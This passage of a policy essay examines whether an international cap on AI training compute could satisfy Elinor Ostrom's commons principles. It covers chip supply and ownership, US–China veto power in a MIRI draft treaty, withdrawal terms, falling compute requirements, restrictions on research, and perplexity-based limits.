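Leakage also weakens a compute cap more than it weakens a carbon policy. Suppose ten countries each emit 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and nine of them cut their emissions by 20 per cent. The total falls by 18 per cent. If a third of that reduction reappears as extra emissions in the tenth country, the total still falls by 12 per cent. Now suppose nine countries ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and the tenth allows a run of 10²⁶. The largest system in the world is then as large as it would have been without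 any ban. If the danger comes from the largest system, the nine bans have at best delayed it.

Stern's warning that local freedom lets companies and governments push burdens onto others is especially serious for AI compute. A permissive country would collect investment and tax revenue, while everyone shared the danger. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* lists competition among decision makers as one of six advantages of polycentric systems. Competition can help cities find cheaper ways to cut emissions, but countries competing for data centres might offer looser rules.

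The European Union's privacy law gives the leading role to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office. Many of the largest technology companies chose Ireland, and critics have long accused the Irish regulator of moving too slowly. By contrast, the European Commission is the only enforcer of the Union's rules on general-purpose AI models, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes. Under those rules, a company therefore can't look for the most lenient of 27 national regulators.

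Whether overlapping authorities make people safer depends on how many of them must approve a training run. Suppose three regulators each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous run, and their mistakes are independent. If a developer needs permission from all three, the chance that the run goes ahead is 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. If permission from any one is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent.

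Requiring unanimous permission also blocks more safe runs. If each of three regulators wrongly rejects 10 per cent of safe runs, and their mistakes are independent, about 27 per cent of safe runs would be blocked. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, however, when all three read the same test results from the same company. The MIRI draft errs on the side of caution by requiring both American and Chinese inspectors to approve a supervised run. Rivals with different sources and different fears are also less likely to make the same mistake than two offices of one government.

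National regulators may also yield to domestic pressure. China created a separate electricity regulator in 2003, but the state's economic planners kept control of prices, and the government abolished the regulator ten years later. An AI regulator would face stronger pressure if its government saw the leading companies as national assets.

In Ostrom's account of polycentric systems, larger units can deal with local tyrants and people who contribute nothing, pay for expensive science, and stop the wealthy from escaping into tax havens. Developers could similarly escape a compute cap by moving to a country that allowed unlimited training. The central body would therefore need to set the cap, the method of counting FLOP and the conditions for obtaining chips. National agencies could license developers, keep the registers and set stricter limits if they wished.

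Ostrom's principle of nested enterprises carries over to a compute cap with layers of authority, although Cox and colleagues found weaker evidence for it than for her other principles. The better reason for having layers is that an international body is unlikely to know every data centre in Brazil or India as well as a competent local regulator does. It would need that regulator's help even if it could overrule the regulator's decisions.

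### The right to organise when the users are states

Ostrom's seventh principle assumes that a higher authority could override the users' rules. No one can forbid the United States and China from signing a treaty, so they satisfy the principle automatically. But they gain less from it than villagers do, because they have no government to call on against a persistent cheat.

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. If they are right, the United States and China could reach an agreement as Ostrom's herders did, without waiting for a ruler to impose one. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that frontier AI development and deployment can be constrained in ways that can be verified, reported and independently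 audited.

Constraints on a company's whole process can cover more than a limit on FLOP, including how developers test a system and when they release it. Auditors would need to know the company well, which favours regulators close to it. But a Chinese official who received a favourable report from an American auditor would still want a reason to believe it. Even a layered scheme therefore needs some checking across borders, which independent auditing at home can't replace.

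The seventh principle is harder to satisfy for every other country. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors could veto a run that South Korea's own regulator had approved, leaving South Korea in much the same position as the Canadian fishers of Port Lameron. Smaller countries that wanted their own agreement on AI would also need the two powers to tolerate it, because one of them could threaten their supply of chips.

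A cap cannot fully respect each country's right to make its own rules, because it removes the right to permit larger runs. The principle can still limit the agency's other powers. A country that stays below the cap could keep control over privacy, copyright, the use of AI in schools and most other questions, and the agency would have no reason to interfere.

Similar arguments arise within countries. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that unless Congress acts on AI, American states have a political opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens. State laws could provide some of the experiments that Ostrom valued. But they would be prone to leakage, because a developer can rent a data centre in another state even more easily than in another country.

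### Companies that agree to slow down

Private companies do have a government above them, and it may have good reason to stop them organising. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). According to the lawsuit, most of the coordination took place on 12 September. Amodei published an essay that day calling for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it.

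If publicly agreeing with an essay counts as an agreement between competitors, it may violate American antitrust law. The law lets a company decide on its own to slow down, even after hearing that a rival might do the same, but it does not normally let the two promise each other to offer customers less. A good motive may not be a defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would endanger public safety. In 1956 an appeals court upheld the price-fixing conviction of a Gulf Coast shrimpers' association under the same law.

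The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear that AI could escape human control and kill everyone, but he does not want private agreements between powerful companies to govern its safety. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, said there was "no world" in which he would grant the exemption, because the companies could use it to collude and stifle competition.

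Hawley's worry is close to Ostrom's reason for excluding groups that could form a cartel from her study. When irrigators limit their water use, the benefits and costs fall mostly on themselves. When the leading AI companies limit improvement, customers bear part of the cost, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies are preventing a disaster or saving money on research. The seventh principle therefore gives companies a weak claim to make binding rules among themselves. A narrow waiver that let them share evidence of danger, while officials monitored their discussions, would be easier to justify than permission to agree on a pace of improvement. A cap set by law would avoid most of the difficulty because the companies would be obeying a statute rather than making an agreement with their rivals.

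Eleven days after the lawsuit, the White House approved a different kind of self-regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The plan centres on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

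The accord gives companies the official recognition that Ostrom's villagers often lacked, but little of what made the villagers' own rules effective. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. A Valencian farmer who took water out of turn could expect to answer to other farmers on Thursday morning, whereas a company that broke the accord would answer mainly to its own board, whose members have a financial interest in its success.

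## How concentration changes boundaries and rule-making

Six signatures were enough for the White House accord because very few companies build the largest AI systems or the chips that run them. In a fishery, by contrast, dozens or thousands of people take fish, and almost anyone can get a boat. This concentration makes it easier to define what a compute cap covers and whom it binds, but it also lets a few governments write the rules for everyone else.

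### Who makes AI chips and who owns them

Every advanced AI chip depends on a handful of suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of advanced logic chips, the processors that do the arithmetic. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States are the only makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies those processors with data. According to Scher and colleagues, most AI chips come from one family of TSMC processes that probably only two or three plants can run.

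Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Google held around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. It estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI also reported in 2026 that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024.

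*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) breaks down Epoch's figures another way. By its count, Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies and attributed 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. The paper calls these units "chips", but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents, because if Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world's stock, the total is about 20 million.

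Newer figures count chips by country instead of by owner. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers had brought an estimated 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's compute. China's own industry is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory.

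Some of the best-known developers own hardly any chips. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, up from 103,000 in 2023. An agency would therefore have to deal with the companies that own the chips as well as the developers that rent them.

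### A boundary around chips

Stern rejected Ostrom's principle of clear boundaries for global commons, but it may be the easiest of her eight principles for a compute cap to meet. An agency could register every new AI chip at the factory and track it to a declared data centre.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that such tracking would work today. If it failed, governments could halt production, since so few plants are involved. They consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible for now because it would have to be very large and complex. A secret factory would become more feasible if dangerous AI needed much less computing power, but it would still be easier to find than the hidden clusters that could break the cap.

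The MIRI draft's registration threshold of 16 H100s applies to a cluster's memory as well as its computing capacity. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if they work together over a network, or if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Two standard servers with eight H100s each could be in one building without exceeding the threshold, but a third would exceed it. Few people would exceed it by accident, and owners can check by counting their chips.

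The boundary around users is less clear, because a company can use chips in a country where it has no office. In the review by Cox and colleagues, clear boundaries around users had one of the best records of any principle. The MIRI draft would nevertheless let customers from non-member countries keep renting chips inside the coalition. Scher and colleagues accept this because the Technical Body would monitor the chips whoever rented them, and they note that members could ban such rentals if necessary. The draft therefore relies on the boundary around the hardware for much of the control that a village gets from its list of members.

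### Old chips and Taiwan

Chips that companies bought before the agreement are harder to bring inside the boundary. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace many of the chips with no known owner, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for.

New chips could soon account for most of the total computing power. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at that rate, the chips in use today will make up 40 per cent of it in one year and 16 per cent in two.

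Scher and colleagues answer that the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, whatever their share of the total. On their assumptions about efficiency, a thousand H100s, or one-thousandth of the missing million, could break the cap by carrying out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days.

If the agency tracks every new chip, the untracked stock will become obsolete within a few years, which will help more than dilution. Until then, the boundary depends on the inspectors' ability to find old chips. Small collections of chips leave another gap. The draft forbids owners to pool them into larger clusters or move them between sites to avoid monitoring, but it calls for only "reasonable efforts" by governments to watch sales.

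Taiwan is a more political problem, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as Chinese territory. Scher and colleagues look to nuclear safeguards for a solution. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States.

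The nuclear arrangement may be hard to copy. China has one of 35 votes on the atomic agency's board, but the MIRI draft would give it a veto over the body that monitored Taiwan's factories, so the Taiwanese government might refuse to let that body in. The draft would then require the factories to stop making AI chips, because the Technical Body could not track what they produced. Taiwan could ignore that demand as a non-member, but it would still need lithography machines from ASML, which members would normally have to refuse to sell.

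China and the United States would both lose from such a quarrel. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply disruptions as the United States, so Beijing has a strong reason to keep the factories running. That makes a compromise plausible, but the scheme's clearest boundary would still depend on one of the world's most dangerous territorial disputes.

### Why a few large users can organise

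Under Ostrom's third principle, users help make the rules. Agreement should be easier to reach with only a few large users, for reasons the economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

Suppose a flood wall would cost 20 units and bring a village benefits worth 100. If ten households would benefit equally, each would gain 10, so none would build the wall alone and each might wait for the others. But if one landowner would receive 40 of the 100 units, that landowner could pay for the whole wall and still come out 20 ahead. In general, a member will provide something for the group alone if:

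member's share of the benefit × total benefit > total cost

Olson expected large members of a group to carry more than their share of the burden because others can benefit without contributing. He also thought that small groups organise more easily because their members notice who fails to contribute.

Two of the Californian groundwater basins Ostrom studied fit well with the argument that users agree on limits more quickly when one of them is dominant. In Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena pumped about as much water as all the other users combined. It went to court in 1937, and by 1944 a judge had approved limits that nearly all the users accepted. West Basin had about 500 users, none as dominant as Pasadena, and a similar case there lasted from 1945 to 1961.

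The United States and China could play Pasadena's part. Under the MIRI draft, the members of the Executive Council would pay for the whole organisation, much as Olson would expect. But neither country can make itself safe alone, as the landowner did by paying for the wall. Restraint by either one achieves little if a company in the other trains above the cap. Their size makes them better able to organise a cap, but it doesn't make them more willing, because the countries with the most chips also have the most to give up.

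### What inequality does to the rules

Studies of local commons show mixed results on inequality among users, and the economists Jean-Marie Baland and Jean-Philippe Platteau called its effect ambiguous. A large user has more reason to contribute to conservation, as Olson argued. But small users with little at stake have less reason to hold back, and a single rule that suits both is hard to find.

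Irrigation studies are more discouraging. Jeff Dayton-Johnson found that farmers in Mexico maintained their canals less well where landholdings were more unequal. Pranab Bardhan found that, across 48 irrigation communities in South India, more unequal landholding generally went with less cooperation. Farmers who believed that the local elite had written the water rules also spoke less favourably of the system and of how well others followed the rules. These are correlations, and unequal villages may differ in other ways, but they suggest that who writes the rules matters as well as their content.

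Stern raised the same worry about global resources. He asked why the heaviest users would design rules that protect everyone if they could push the damage onto others. He pointed to parts of the American coal and oil industries, which had helped stir up opposition to climate science to block limits on emissions. He wanted negotiators to ask which groups should help make which rules, since no process could involve every user in everything.

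AI developers would be among the victims of a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to want the cap to work but not to share its burdens fairly. For example, under the MIRI draft, the United States and China, as the two Council members, could each veto any exemption from the training limits. They could approve each other's exemptions and block those of every other country.

### Two vetoes or one conference

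Under the MIRI draft, those two governments would hold most of the power to make rules. They would set policy together, and each could veto any decision by the Technical Body. In an emergency, the Director-General could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The Council would also have to agree before any challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site), so either government could block an inspection of its own data centres.

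Other members may speak but not vote. They can recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but may reject. They can attend a review conference every three years, and the Council may invite some of them to its debates and show them sensitive information. The Council must send every proposed amendment to all members with an explanation, but the amendment takes effect as soon as the United States and China agree.

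This would reach far into other countries' affairs. If ASML wanted to sell a lithography machine to a memory factory in South Korea, both Washington and Beijing would have to consent, even if the Netherlands and South Korea belonged to the coalition. The Council could also limit how many AI chips the world's factories made each year, though most of those factories are in countries without a vote.

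The draft comes close to meeting Ostrom's version of the principle, which concerns users, because the United States and China have more than four-fifths of the AI compute installed since 2022. It falls far short of Stern's version, which includes everyone at risk, because the two countries have only about a fifth of the world's people, and many of those people have little say in their government's decisions.

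Miotti's 2023 draft treaty comes closer to treating states as equals. It would be open to every state, and all members would take part in the yearly review of the thresholds.

| | The MIRI draft | Miotti's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the thresholds | The Technical Body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | A future agency, with a yearly conference of all members to review them |
| How members vote | The two Council members decide by consensus, and the rest have no vote | The text gives no voting rule |
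| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 6 months |
| What a leaving country must give up | Its large AI clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment | Nothing |

Miotti's conference looks fairer, but it has no specified voting rule. A simple majority rule would let countries with no large AI clusters outvote those that have nearly all of them, while a unanimity rule would let any member block a change. The treaty would also take effect 60 days after any two countries ratified it, so Malta and Monaco could bring it into force without binding any country able to violate it.

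### Testing the defence of the two vetoes

Scher and colleagues defend their Council by arguing that the agreement must adapt quickly, which it can do best if few governments have to approve each change. They also argue that the agreement cannot work without the United States and China, whose power will give them an outsized say under any design.

Speed is a good reason to limit the number of vetoes. Suppose each government independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a change that the agreement needs. The chance that two governments both accept it is 81 per cent (0.9²). If nine more governments join and each has a veto, the chance that all eleven accept it falls to about 31 per cent (0.9¹¹).

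It is a much weaker reason to deny the others a vote. Suppose the same nine governments decide by majority, while the United States and China keep their vetoes. The chance that at least five of the nine accept the change is 99.9 per cent, so its overall chance of passing stays at about 81 per cent. Including the nine would hinder decisions more than this calculation suggests, because real governments vote in blocs and more delegations would make talks longer. But the others could have a real say without preventing the Council from making decisions.

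Existing institutions mix votes and vetoes in this way. A substantive UN Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. The original Montreal Protocol of 1987 let two-thirds of its voting members tighten the limits on ozone-destroying chemicals if they accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption of those chemicals. Big consumers could together block a change, but small countries' votes still counted toward the two-thirds.

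The Montreal formula would suit AI less well. If changes needed votes representing half the world's compute, the United States, with 72 per cent, could block any change, but China, with 10 per cent, could not. China would be unlikely to accept that. A rule requiring consent from the United States, China and a majority of the other members would be easier to negotiate.

Scher and colleagues are right that the two powers' consent is indispensable, but so is that of other countries, because the boundary around new chips depends on Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. If seats go to countries whose consent is indispensable, the Netherlands and South Korea have a strong claim to one, and Taiwan would too if its status allowed. The draft leaves room for this, since Scher and colleagues expect that the Council may admit states with "significant power or specific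 leverage over AI development" and leave its final membership to the negotiators. This does not help countries such as Nigeria and Indonesia, which have many people at risk but no chokepoint to bargain with.

Consent would also mean something different than it did for Ostrom's two herders, who could refuse a bad contract and be no worse off. A country that stayed out of the coalition would lose access to new AI chips and might face economic sanctions. Scher and colleagues may be right to expect nearly every state to join, but high membership would not show that members thought the rules were fair.

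### When a large user can leave

Equal vetoes would not get the United States and China equal terms, because the United States would do better without an agreement. Suppose a cap would be worth 10 units in total, which the two would divide through exemptions and other terms. Without it, the United States would get 4 and China 2. If they split the remaining 4 units evenly, the United States ends up with 6 and China with 4. The American lead in chips gives the United States this advantage now, and it would keep some of it for as long as it could credibly threaten to leave.

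The MIRI draft is meant to make leaving difficult. A country must give twelve months' notice and, during that year, either transfer its large clusters and chipmaking equipment to Council-approved recipients abroad or permanently disable them, under supervision. After it leaves, the remaining members may still act against it, with force as a last resort, if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues found little precedent for the duty to surrender equipment. Most treaties require only notice, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires just 90 days of it.

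These rules would restrain a small country far more than a superpower. To leave lawfully, the United States would have to ship abroad or destroy most of the world's AI computing power, and no other country could make it do so. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions failed to stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea is much weaker than the United States. The withdrawal article also leaves a departing power in its Council seat, so it could veto decisions about its own departure during its last year.

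A year's notice is of little use if the country keeps its chips. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, a million H100s could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run, a thousand times the legal limit, in about twelve days. OpenAI alone had more capacity than that in 2025. The notice period protects other countries only if inspectors stay in the data centres until the chips are gone.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would let either one permanently shut down the other's chips. That would make leaving damaging even for a superpower, but each could also use the switches in an unrelated crisis to cripple the hospitals, banks and companies that rely on the other's chips. Alternatively, new chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep running, so a country's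 licences would expire if it left.

They could also place important clusters in third countries, which could seize or destroy the hardware if its owner withdrew. This would give some smaller states a power the draft otherwise denies them, because a government hosting an American or Chinese cluster would be hard to ignore when the Council changed the rules.

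## Whether the rules can keep fitting the conditions

The Council would have to revise the rules often, because a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP will not mean the same thing for long. Under Ostrom's second principle, rules should suit local conditions, and what people give up should be in proportion to what they gain. In their review, Cox and colleagues found that both parts of this principle have a strong record in villages.

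### What a FLOP buys

Törbel's herders had generations to learn how many cows their mountain could feed, and that number changed little. Each household's limit also adjusted automatically, because a household short of winter hay had to send up fewer cows. A compute cap fixed in a treaty doesn't adjust as conditions change. Engineers learn to get more out of each operation, so the best system anyone may lawfully train under the same cap improves every year.

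Researchers disagree about how fast this happens. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen nearly threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, and the MIRI draft relies on that figure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, later arrived at about sixfold. They put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability, then worked out how much of the improvement extra compute could explain. Within families of Meta's Llama models, which shared a training recipe and differed in size, capability rose by about 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of *e* (roughly 2.7). The best models gained another 0.297 points a year that compute did not explain. Expressed as a saving in compute, that is:

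*e*^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times a year

The first of those numbers rests on twelve models from one company, and the researchers' estimates ranged from no saving to fiftyfold a year, depending on which family they used. Their central estimate was ninefold when they followed the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest scores. At the low end, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed the gains from individual inventions and estimated about 2.1-fold a year for the period up to 2023.

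These rates matter most for clusters of 16 H100s, the largest the MIRI draft would allow outside a registered facility. Running at a realistic 40 per cent of full speed, sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. (Scher and colleagues' estimate of two years assumes the chips hardly ever wait for data.) Few people would bother with a five-year training run. But after three years of sixfold annual gains in efficiency, the same capability would take 10²⁴ ÷ 6³, or about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The sixteen chips could finish that in eight and a half days, and the run would need no permission because it would fall below the Monitored Threshold of 10²² FLOP.

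| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s | Years until the run falls below 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 1.1 × 10²³ | 6.5 months | 6.2 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²² | 68 days | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 8.5 days | 2.6 |
| 9-fold | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 2.5 days | 2.1 |

Even the slowest of these rates gives the thresholds about six years, and Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades.

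### Anthropic's disclosure

The last column of the table also shows how long a system that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would take to fit under a cap of 10²⁴, since that is a hundredfold reduction. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). If progress continued at roughly these rates, developers could lawfully match many of those models within two to six years of a cap taking effect.

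Belfield's agency would have a more immediate problem, because its threshold of about 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed most of 2026's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving the company Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June, although it expects this to cover more of its own models than of most rivals'.

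Some readers thought the news weakened the case for compute agreements in general. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed to Plan A, a proposal that would publish algorithmic advances on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than outsiders had assumed, unwatched clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Nesov guessed that matching Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP even with the newest methods. That is a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit, so the disclosure weakens thresholds set near the frontier more than those set far below it.

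### Whether small runs share in the gains

The table assumes that better methods help small runs as much as large ones, which may not be true. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique that saves only about a tenth of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues gave the same warning about their own estimate, which assumes one rate of improvement for runs of every size because they lacked the data to test anything else.

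Gundlach and colleagues tested this on small models by removing inventions one at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Most inventions saved less than half the compute. Switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer that underlies today's language models saved far more, and the advantage grew with scale. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest standard of performance and 29 times at a stricter one. When they projected their results to the large training runs of 2023, they could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, compared with less than a hundredfold for small runs. Their biggest models had under 30 million parameters, so the projection goes far beyond anything they trained.

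If they are right, a developer hiding sixteen chips would benefit less from new methods than the table suggests. The cap itself might also slow research, because nobody could discover techniques that help only in enormous runs. But Gundlach and colleagues projected their large gains for runs of about 10²² FLOP, well below the cap, so researchers would still have many techniques to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers might also adapt to a lasting limit on compute by developing methods that make ever better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

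Secrecy could also slow the spread of new methods. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that leading companies may keep their best techniques to themselves, which would hold back smaller developers. An agency could not rely on this for long, since one leak or theft would undo it. Secrecy also makes it harder for the agency to know what its threshold permits. Only a few companies know how much capability 10²⁴ FLOP can now produce, whereas herders who share a pasture can all see the grass.

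### Lowering the limit every year

Both drafts address this problem. Miotti calls the thresholds "imperfect proxies" and expects the yearly review to lower them, because dangerous systems will need less and less compute. In the MIRI draft, the Director-General can use the thirty-day emergency power to change the training thresholds, the size of cluster that owners must register, and the boundaries of forbidden research.

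A yearly review is slow but tolerable if progress is steady. Methods that improve sixfold a year improve by about 16 per cent a month, so a few weeks' delay hardly matters. Sudden jumps are harder to handle. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Emergency powers would help only if the agency heard about such an invention before other people used it.

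Repeatedly lowering the cap creates a larger difficulty, because the agency would have to lower the registration threshold with it to keep the same hold on capability. If methods improved threefold a year, a threshold of 16 H100s would fall to about 0.6 of one chip after three years. If they improved sixfold a year, it would fall to 0.07 of a chip, or roughly 73 trillion operations a second, which a high-end gaming card can manage. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that hidden sites would become much harder to find well before then. Computing per dollar also improves about 1.3-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), in addition to the gains from better methods.

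Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. This limits how far the agency can lower the cap as conditions change, because a low enough cap would cover people's own computers as well as a few large data centres. Under Miotti's ban on possession and use, each reduction in the cap could also outlaw systems that developers had trained lawfully the year before.

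### Restricting research

If the agency can't keep lowering the limit, it can try to stop the progress that makes lowering it necessary. The MIRI draft does this by restricting research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are controversial and "normally a bad idea", but they see no alternative. They worry about steady improvement, sudden jumps, and the possibility that somebody will find a way to build AI with far less compute than today's neural networks need. In that last case, limits on chips would achieve little.

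A cap without restrictions on research would make the problem worse. Companies that could no longer outspend each other on compute would have to compete by developing better methods, which would undermine the cap.

The draft defines frontier methods broadly, including network design, the selection and generation of training data, the way text is divided into tokens and the procedures for adjusting parameters. It leaves out techniques that don't change a trained model, such as better prompts, although in Miotti's draft new prompting techniques are one reason to lower the threshold. Scher and colleagues expect the rules to affect few people directly, since only thousands or perhaps tens of thousands have the skills to contribute. They hope for negligible damage outside AI but accept that the rules might have to be fairly broad within it.

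Limits on research restrict what people may investigate and publish, so they could apply to a graduate student with a laptop, while limits on hardware apply to the owners of expensive machines. The farmers Ostrom studied accepted strict limits on how much water they took, but nobody forbade them to study irrigation. States have restricted research on nuclear and chemical weapons, as Scher and colleagues point out, but improvements in data selection or numerical optimisation have many ordinary uses. The Director-General could also change the boundaries of restricted research overnight for a month, and the draft foresees adding other approaches to AI if they begin to look dangerous.

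Enforcement would be weakest for runs below 10²² FLOP, where better methods would undermine the cap most. Inspectors would check that supervised runs used only approved techniques, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of illegal research. Runs below the threshold would get no such check, even as better methods made them more powerful.

AI systems now do some of the research too. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects progress to speed up as they take over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that once somebody had trained a system able to automate much of AI development, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training. Their draft places few controls on use. The longer governments wait to impose a cap, the more likely it is that the models left in circulation could help defeat it.

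### Limiting measured capability instead

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but they use the amount of computation that went into it, measured in FLOP, as a stand-in. Miotti's treaty lets governments add national rules based on test scores or dangerous capabilities, but its common limit also starts from FLOP.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed tracking perplexity, a measure that falls between the two (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a better model would score lower. Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring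 AI.

This measure fits changing conditions better than FLOP does, because a better training method improves the score. It would also have registered a recent acceleration. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on text from the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen about seven times as fast. The figures come from one company and don't separate the effect of better methods from that of greater compute. Even so, a committee that met once a year could have missed most of the change.

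Perplexity is harder to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides words into more tokens than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to guess, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to a shared limit than they were. Measuring the score per character of text would remove that distortion. A more serious problem is that perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could therefore use reinforcement learning to make its models much more capable while staying within the limit.

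Developers could also cheat on a perplexity limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that can never produce the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, so it would pass every limit, however capable it was. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might miss subtler ones, such as training data chosen to worsen the score. A compute cap avoids this problem because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses the same amount of compute even if the developer trains the model badly.

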